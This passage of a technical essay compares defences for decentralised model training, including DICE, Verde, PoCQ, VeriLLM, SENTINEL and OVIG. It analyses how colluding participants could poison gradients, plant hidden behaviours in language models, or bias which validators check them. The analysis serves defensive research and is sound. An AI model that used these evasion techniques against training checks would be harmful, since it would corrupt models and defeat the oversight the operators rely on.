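2. Validators choose subtasks at random and publish commitments to their results. Each commitment includes the validator's identity, so nobody can reuse another validator's.
3. If two results conflict, the contract draws a committee in proportion to stake, and the committee votes. A committee also always votes on the final combination.
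4. Once enough validators have completed enough subtasks, the contract fixes a group of them. A fresh random value then assigns more subtasks to each member.
5. The validators reveal their full results, and the contract pays rewards and imposes fines.

As in BTARD, participants can't know the step 4 assignments before the contract has fixed the group. New validators normally must wait two rounds before joining a committee, so they can't register after seeing a favourable random value.

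Lin and colleagues assume that honest validators hold more than two-thirds of the stake. This alone doesn't guarantee an honest majority of validators. Ten honest validators with 21 units each would hold 70 percent of the stake even if 90 colluders had one unit each. DICE therefore accepts only deposits between a minimum E and 1.5E. Since the average deposit is at most 1.5 times the smallest, colluders with less than a third of the stake must make up less than

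1/3 × 1.5 = 1/2

of the validators. The true limit is slightly lower. Even if every colluder deposits the minimum and every honest validator the maximum, the colluders make up less than 43 percent.

DICE also requires at least 100 validators, but its formula often gives a higher number. With sixteen updates and the recommended four subtasks per validator, the formula gives about 600 validators, and about 500 of them must join the random check. At least 200 of those 500 are honest, and the chance that none of them draws a given subtask is about (27/31)²⁰⁰, or one in a trillion. The minimum of 100 is enough only if each validator does more than half of the subtasks. Sixteen volunteers couldn't meet either requirement.

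The resulting theorem covers each subtask separately. If the validators reach a final result, the probability that they accepted a subtask result that breaks the rules is below 10⁻¹². This is a strong guarantee against colluding validators, but it doesn't rule out a poisoned model, because a malicious update that does well on the test set passes even if every validator is honest.

The guarantee also depends on the two-thirds assumption, which the incentives support but can't ensure. DICE keeps stakes and rewards locked until a validator has done more work without being caught, and its fine for provoking a conflict is larger than anything the validator could earn from the conflict. However, if honest validators have deposited $1 million in total, an attacker can reach the one-third limit by depositing $500,000.

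### Verde: one disputed operation

A vote is unnecessary if an honest referee can determine who is right. Arun and colleagues at Gensyn, a company building a market for machine-learning computation, developed Verde, a protocol that lets a referee do this using little compute. Verde relies on the fact that two computations with the same starting point and different results must diverge at some first operation.

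Suppose two trainers disagree about the outcome of an 8,000-step run, and each has kept a checkpoint every 400 steps. They resolve the dispute as follows:

1. They send the referee hashes of their checkpoints. The first mismatch narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
2. They rerun those steps with a checkpoint every 20 steps, then rerun the disputed 20 steps and hash every step. This identifies the first step on which they disagree.
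3. They send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation that differs.
4. If the trainers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee looks at the agreed model. If they disagree about its input, the referee traces where the input came from.
5. If only the outputs differ, the referee recomputes that single operation.

The trainers repeat about 5 percent of the run. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. Keeping more checkpoints reduces the repeated work but takes more storage, up to several terabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

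Peer gradient checking already identifies the disputed step, so it would need only the later part of Verde's procedure. In BTARD, every other peer must recompute a whole gradient after an accusation. With Verde, the accuser and the accused would do most of the computation, so it would also be harder to waste the group's computing power by provoking accusations.

The referee can identify the false result only if honest machines produce identical bits. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of additions. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum. RepOps computes different entries in parallel but always adds the terms within each entry in the same order.

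The overhead depends heavily on the hardware. The increase of about 60 percent mentioned earlier was for a data-centre card. On an older card with 16 gigabytes of memory, training the same model took nearly five times as long as with standard software. RepOps also supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single card. Arun and colleagues left computation across several cards, including the all-reduce step, for future work. *TAO* (2025) tolerates small numerical differences, so results don't have to match bit for bit.

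With Verde, one honest validator is enough to defeat any number of dishonest ones, but only if the draw assigns it to the job. As with ACCUSE, no dispute arises if the only validator assigned is an accomplice, so the catch probability still includes the factor 1 − δ.

The referee must be honest too, and Arun and colleagues suggest using a smart contract or a jury of verifiers. A jury could again have a colluding majority, although each juror has much less to compute. A smart contract depends on a trustworthy blockchain, and Ethereum's contracts have no built-in support for the decimal arithmetic that neural networks use. Arun and colleagues have not yet adapted the referee to run on Ethereum, and they do not settle how trainers and checkers would be paid.

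### A saboteur who is willing to pay

These fines work well against people who cheat to save computing costs, because they gain little from each cheat. A saboteur may value the damage far more. If one false gradient is worth $1,000 to an attacker with seven of the sixteen peers, the fine has to exceed $26,700. In the Proof of Sampling example, the same benefit would raise the necessary stake by about $151,000, and every honest participant would have to deposit that larger stake too.

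A smaller fine does not stop attackers who are willing to pay it. With one validator, seven colluders who attack together can send about 124 false gradients before the peers ban them all. If each colluder forfeits a $100 deposit, the attack costs $700, or less than $6 per false gradient.

The attacker may recover part of the fine if an accomplice is the first to report the cheating. *EigenAI* (2026), a system for verifiable inference, gives part of a cheater's lost stake to whoever challenged the result and part to the verifiers. If the challenger's share is half, the accomplice gets half of the fine back. DICE avoids this by destroying the forfeited money.

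Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer may profit from a corrupted model. They mention an intern's attack on language-model training at ByteDance, which reportedly sought $1.1 million in damages. Their checks would probably miss a small attack. With 50 of 1,000 stages checked and no accomplices among the validators, a trainer who corrupts one stage has a 97.5 percent chance of escaping detection, and one who corrupts ten has a chance of about 78 percent. The chance falls to 1 percent only at about 180 corrupted stages.

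One proposal would limit how much damage each stage can do. Trainers would publish compressed copies of their weights, and validators would look first at stages with unusually large changes. A saboteur could respond by keeping every change small, as under Proof-of-Learning, but would then have to corrupt more stages to do the same damage and would face more random checks.

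## How recent training networks assign their checkers, 2025–2026

Designers of recent training networks have mostly dropped BTARD's central idea of having randomly drawn peers recompute one another's gradients. None of six recent systems uses it in working form. OVIG comes closest, with a committee that repeats randomly chosen stretches of training, but the committee checks a single hired provider. VeriLLM has randomly drawn workers repeat one another's computations, but only for inference. In Psyche, a network for training language models over the internet, participants are supposed to recompute one another's results, but Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* calls a practical version an open problem. The other three judge submissions without repeating the work: the Covenant-72B run, the monitoring system SENTINEL, and PoCQ, a system for hospitals that Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury describe in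 *PoCQ* (2026).

| System | Who checks | Source of the random choice | Can a cheat know the choice before committing? | Does the checker repeat the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTARD | Randomly drawn peers | Number drawn jointly by the peers | No | Yes, gradients |
| Psyche | Randomly drawn witnesses | Seed from a smart contract | Unspecified | No |
| Covenant-72B | A separate validator | Unspecified in the run's report | Unspecified | No |
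| PoCQ | Four to six peers per worker | Hash of the previous block | Yes | No |
| VeriLLM | Randomly drawn workers | Scheduler's verifiable random function | Only with the scheduler's help | Yes, inference |
| SENTINEL | Trusted nodes | None, since they check everything | No choice to predict | No |
| OVIG | A committee | Commitments plus a later public value | No | Yes, parts of one provider's training |

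### What the large open runs check

In Psyche, a smart contract called the coordinator keeps the list of participants and supplies random seeds that determine who trains on which data and which participants serve as witnesses. In each step, the participants train and share their results, and the witnesses then report to the coordinator. Training continues if enough witnesses report.

A witness uses a Bloom filter to report which results it has received. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. For each result the witness receives, several hash functions pick positions in the row, and the witness sets those bits to 1. The witness has probably received a result if all of that result's positions hold a 1, and has not received it if any of them holds a 0.

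Nous Research lists correctness among the things that witnesses verify, but witnesses only record which results they received, so they can't tell whether a gradient is correct. A poisoner who shares a false gradient on time passes. Because witnesses don't check gradients, it hardly matters whether participants can predict who they will be. Colluding witnesses could still vouch for results that never arrived or interrupt the run by withholding their reports.

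Psyche's compression, like the usual rounding differences, makes it difficult to check results by recomputing them. Participants share only the largest components of their processed gradients, and their copies of the model differ slightly, so two honest participants with the same data may select different components. Nous Research therefore wants to compare results by combining three measures of similarity: how many components they share, the total difference in their values, and the number of positions where they disagree. An attacker could fool any one of these measures alone, for example by shuffling components. Nous Research hasn't yet measured how much damage attackers could do with small changes that stay within the similarity limits.

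Psyche's first large run, which trained a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience, admitted only approved participants, according to Lidin and colleagues. It therefore didn't need gradient checks to keep strangers out. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says that run demonstrated that training over the internet works at this scale. It announces experiments with training data and further training of an existing 36-billion-parameter model, but no plans to recompute participants' results.

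The Covenant-72B run admitted strangers, and at least 70 participants contributed over its course. In an average round, 24.4 participants submitted updates and 16.9 had theirs included, out of a maximum of 20. A validator running a program called Gauntlet chose which updates to include. It ran quick checks on every submission, such as whether the participant's model was still in step with the shared one. It tested a subset more closely by applying each update to the model and measuring whether the error on a small amount of text fell. The results fed a ranking that carried over from round to round, so a participant's standing didn't depend on a single test.

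This takes far less computation than repeating the work. Each participant used at least eight data-centre graphics cards and trained for about 20 minutes before submitting one combined update. Recomputing that update would have taken the validator just as long on a similar machine.

Participants uploaded their updates before the validator scored them, so they could exploit the sampling only by predicting it. Lidin and colleagues don't explain how the validator picked the subset or whether anyone else could verify the choice. Participants had to trust the validator, much as SETI@home's volunteers trusted its server, and a colluding validator could have favoured its accomplices. An update that lowers the error on ordinary text could also pass while planting a hidden behaviour. The run's success shows that open participation can produce a good model, but it provides little evidence about resistance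 to a coordinated attack.

### Validators who are known in advance

PoCQ is meant for hospitals that can't share patient records, so a validator can't repeat another hospital's training. It compares updates instead:

1. Each worker trains on its own data and publishes a signed hash of its update. It also publishes how much each of the model's weight matrices changed in size.
2. Once all the hashes are in, the worker sends the update to its four to six validators.
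3. Each validator compares the update with the others it holds. In the experiments, it rejected an update if at least two of the four matrices had changed by more than 2.5 times or less than a tenth of the median amount. It also rejected an update that pointed away from the median direction.
4. The validators publish their votes and the numbers behind them, and the majority decides, with votes weighted by reputation.

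The hash of the previous block determines the validators. That hash is public when the round begins, so workers can identify their validators before they commit to an update. The commitments still stop a worker from adapting its update to honest workers' updates or copying another worker's exactly.

Abed and colleagues don't analyse how colluders could use this knowledge. As in Biscotti, colluders could behave honestly until their accomplices form a majority of their validators. If eight of twenty nodes collude and each worker has five validators with equal reputations, a given colluder has such a majority in about 24 percent of rounds. On average, nearly two colluders could attack safely in each round.

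The published numbers wouldn't necessarily expose colluding validators. Anyone can recompute the size test, but it can't detect a reversed update because reversal leaves every size unchanged. The direction test requires the updates themselves, which only the assigned validators hold. Only a worker whose update the group rejected can force a validator to disclose them, by challenging a vote. If colluding validators approve a reversed update and lie about its direction, nobody is allowed to challenge them.

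Abed and colleagues write that no node can influence who audits it, but the node that assembles a block may be able to. The block contains a timestamp, and changing it changes the block's hash, which determines the validators in the next round. Unless the network restricts the timestamp tightly, the node could try many timestamps and publish the block that gives it the best assignment. An Ethereum proposer, by comparison, can only publish or withhold each of its blocks.

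In the collusion experiments, twenty nodes trained a model for 50 rounds to classify images of colon tissue. One series included three, six or nine dishonest validators, which rejected every update they received. PoCQ removed all of the dishonest validators because their votes contradicted the public numbers, and it removed no honest nodes. The model's accuracy stayed between 75.8 and 76.8 percent, compared with 77.6 percent without an attack. When four poisoners joined six dishonest validators, accuracy fell to 67.7 percent. PoCQ again removed the six validators, but it also suspended four honest nodes, so four of the ten remaining nodes were poisoners.

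In another series, the attackers reversed their updates. With eight attackers among the twenty nodes, accuracy was still 77.6 percent, although PoCQ excluded 11 percent of honest updates. With ten attackers, PoCQ excluded 96 percent of honest updates and accuracy fell to 13 percent. Ten attackers were enough to shift the median, which made honest updates look abnormal. Larger committees didn't help, since they contained the same share of attackers.

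Even four attackers could avoid detection with "A Little Is Enough", the attack that required a second validator in BTARD's image experiments. When the nodes held different mixes of images, PoCQ rejected none of the attackers' updates, which agreed with the common direction better than honest updates did. However, these updates lowered the final accuracy by less than one percentage point.

None of these tests includes colluders who approve one another's updates or attackers who wait for a favourable committee. The results show that PoCQ handles unjust rejections well, but not whether it can handle unjust approvals.

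### Committing first and sampling afterwards

VeriLLM makes two random choices, and only one comes after the commitments. A group of workers holds each part of a language model. For every request, one worker in each group does the computation and others verify it. A scheduler assigns these roles with a verifiable random function, using a hash of the request, the part of the model and the size of the group. Others can confirm the assignment but can't calculate it beforehand, because they don't have the scheduler's secret key.

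This assignment happens before the work. Workers receive inference and verification jobs in the same format, so it is hard for them to tell which role they have. But the scheduler has access to the roles, and if it colludes with the worker handling the request, it can reveal whether the verifiers are accomplices before that worker decides whether to cheat.

The later choice catches verifiers who skip the computation:

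1. The worker commits to the intermediate values of its computation.
2. Each verifier recomputes those values and publishes a commitment to its own version.
3. The scheduler gives the verifiers the worker's values. They compare the two versions and commit to a verdict.
4. The scheduler applies its random function to the request and the verifiers' commitments. The output selects some positions among the intermediate values.
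5. The verifiers reveal their verdicts and their values at those positions, and a smart contract compares these with the worker's values.

If a share α of a verifier's values is wrong, the verifier passes a check of n positions with probability at most (1 − α)ⁿ. With a tenth of the values wrong and 47 positions checked, this bound is about 0.7 percent.

The source of the random number matters as much as the order. The security analysis in *VeriLLM* describes a different seed, a plain hash of all the commitments. The last verifier to commit could then calculate the positions itself and keep changing an insignificant digit until the positions suited it. In the example above, this would take about 140 tries on average, which a computer can do very quickly. If the calculation includes the scheduler's secret key, the verifier would need the scheduler's cooperation to do this.

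Colluding verifiers can still approve a false result if they form a majority. If seven of sixteen workers collude and one of them handles a request, the other six will supply at least two of the three verifiers 34 percent of the time. A worker whose result is rejected can ask for a larger committee, which helps honest workers, but a cheating worker has no reason to ask when its accomplices have approved its result. An honest verifier in the minority could submit a cryptographic proof of the error, although *VeriLLM* elsewhere criticises such proofs for taking hours per inference.

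Repeating the work is practical here because inference is much faster to verify than to perform. A language model produces its answer one word fragment at a time, but a verifier has the whole answer and can process all the fragments at once. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, verification took 33 milliseconds, while producing the answer took 1,278. Gradient checking has no comparable shortcut because the original worker already processes its whole batch in parallel.

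### Monitoring instead of duplicating work

*SENTINEL* argues against duplicating work when a model's layers are split among many machines. Having half the machines repeat the other half's work catches every false result but halves the speed of training. Random checks would take less computing power, but *SENTINEL* also rejects them because some attacks ruin a model within a few steps.

This objection is stronger for split models than for BTARD. In a split model, each worker passes its output directly to a worker that holds the next layers, so a false value can spread through the rest of the computation. BTARD's peers average complete gradients and clip outliers, which limits the damage during the dozens of steps it may take to find the attackers.

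SENTINEL places trusted nodes between stages, which are groups of layers. These nodes compare everything that passes through with a running average of earlier values. They measure the difference in four ways and ban a worker after repeated violations, or immediately if a value is extremely far off. Checkers aren't drawn from a pool, so attackers have no draw to predict or influence. But the organisers have to run the trusted nodes themselves and begin training with honest workers only.

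In the main experiments, 128 workers trained a language model with 600 million parameters. Each of the 16 stages had eight workers, two of them malicious, and only a quarter of the malicious workers attacked at once. The table shows some of the results. The loss measures the model's error on new text, so lower is better.

| Attack | Attackers caught | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
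| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Output of layers replaced with zeros | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Gradients replaced with ones | 100% | 10.63 | 3.82 |
| Subtle noise in gradients | 79% | 4.18 | 3.94 |
| 1 percent of gradient signs flipped | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Gradients reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |

SENTINEL caught the strongest attacks within about seven steps. It completely missed several weak attacks on gradients, but these did much less harm. Missing them is reasonable if the attacker wants to stop training, but an attacker who wants to plant a hidden behaviour may not need to raise the loss at all. *SENTINEL* leaves such attacks to future work. Recomputation would expose a reversed gradient even if it did little harm.

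Collusion weakens this defence too. In a test with three malicious workers per stage, detection worked well until more than 60 percent of the malicious workers attacked together. Above that level, the nodes flagged many more honest workers. If more than half of a stage looks abnormal, the nodes treat this as a change in training itself and clear everyone, so colluders with a majority in one stage can protect themselves.

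*SENTINEL* shows that randomly assigning workers to stages makes a malicious majority in any stage unlikely if stages are large enough. Eight workers per stage are too few, because randomly assigning 128 workers, 32 of them malicious, would leave an average of 1.7 of the 16 stages without an honest majority. The experiments avoided this by placing exactly two malicious workers in each stage. For a 99 percent chance of an honest majority in all 16 stages, *SENTINEL*'s formula would require about 60 workers per stage.

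### Recomputing a random part of the training

OVIG keeps recomputation but limits it to a random sample. A client pays a provider to adapt an existing model, and the provider saves checkpoints at regular intervals. After training, the provider publishes commitments to the checkpoints and the final model. The protocol then combines these commitments with a later block hash or randomness beacon value to select the intervals to audit. Each committee member repeats the training in those intervals.

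The provider can't know which intervals will be selected before it commits. To bias the selection, it would have to influence the later public value, for example by paying a block producer to withhold a block. This random choice covers only the intervals. *OVIG* leaves committee selection to other protocols and assumes that most committee members are honest. A colluding majority could approve false work or reject honest work.

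The committee allows for rounding differences by comparing gradients instead of hashes. Before the job starts, the client or someone it appoints repeats a short honest run on different graphics cards and records how far the gradients differ. The protocol uses these differences as limits, then triples them. In tests with ten types of card, no more than 0.43 percent of honest training steps exceeded the limits before tripling. Limits measured on one dataset rejected up to 1.1 percent of honest intervals on another, even after tripling. At that rate, an audit of 20 intervals would fail an honest provider about 20 percent of the time, so the client should measure the limits on the data that the provider will use.

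Within the audited intervals, OVIG detected every tested shortcut, such as skipped data and outdated gradients. Attackers who knew the limits and stayed within them failed to change the model's predictions as they intended. The system's computing overhead was 14.3 percent. As with any random check, OVIG misses attacks outside the audited intervals.

A similar comparison could make BTARD's checks workable on mixed hardware, where honest gradients have different hashes. OVIG's verifiers can compare a random sample of entries instead of all of them. For a gradient with about 25 million entries, a sample of 200,000 gave almost the same limits and cut the comparison time from 7.3 seconds to 0.04. BTARD's peers could commit to their gradients in a way that lets them prove individual entries later, and draw the entries to compare after everyone has committed. The validator would still have to recompute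 the whole gradient.

This would replace BTARD's exact verdicts with a tolerance. Honest peers might still disagree about borderline gradients, and colluders could make small false changes at every step. *OVIG*'s results against attackers who stay within the limits are encouraging, but they come from a single provider adapting an already trained model. Many colluding peers training a model from scratch would have far more steps to accumulate small changes.
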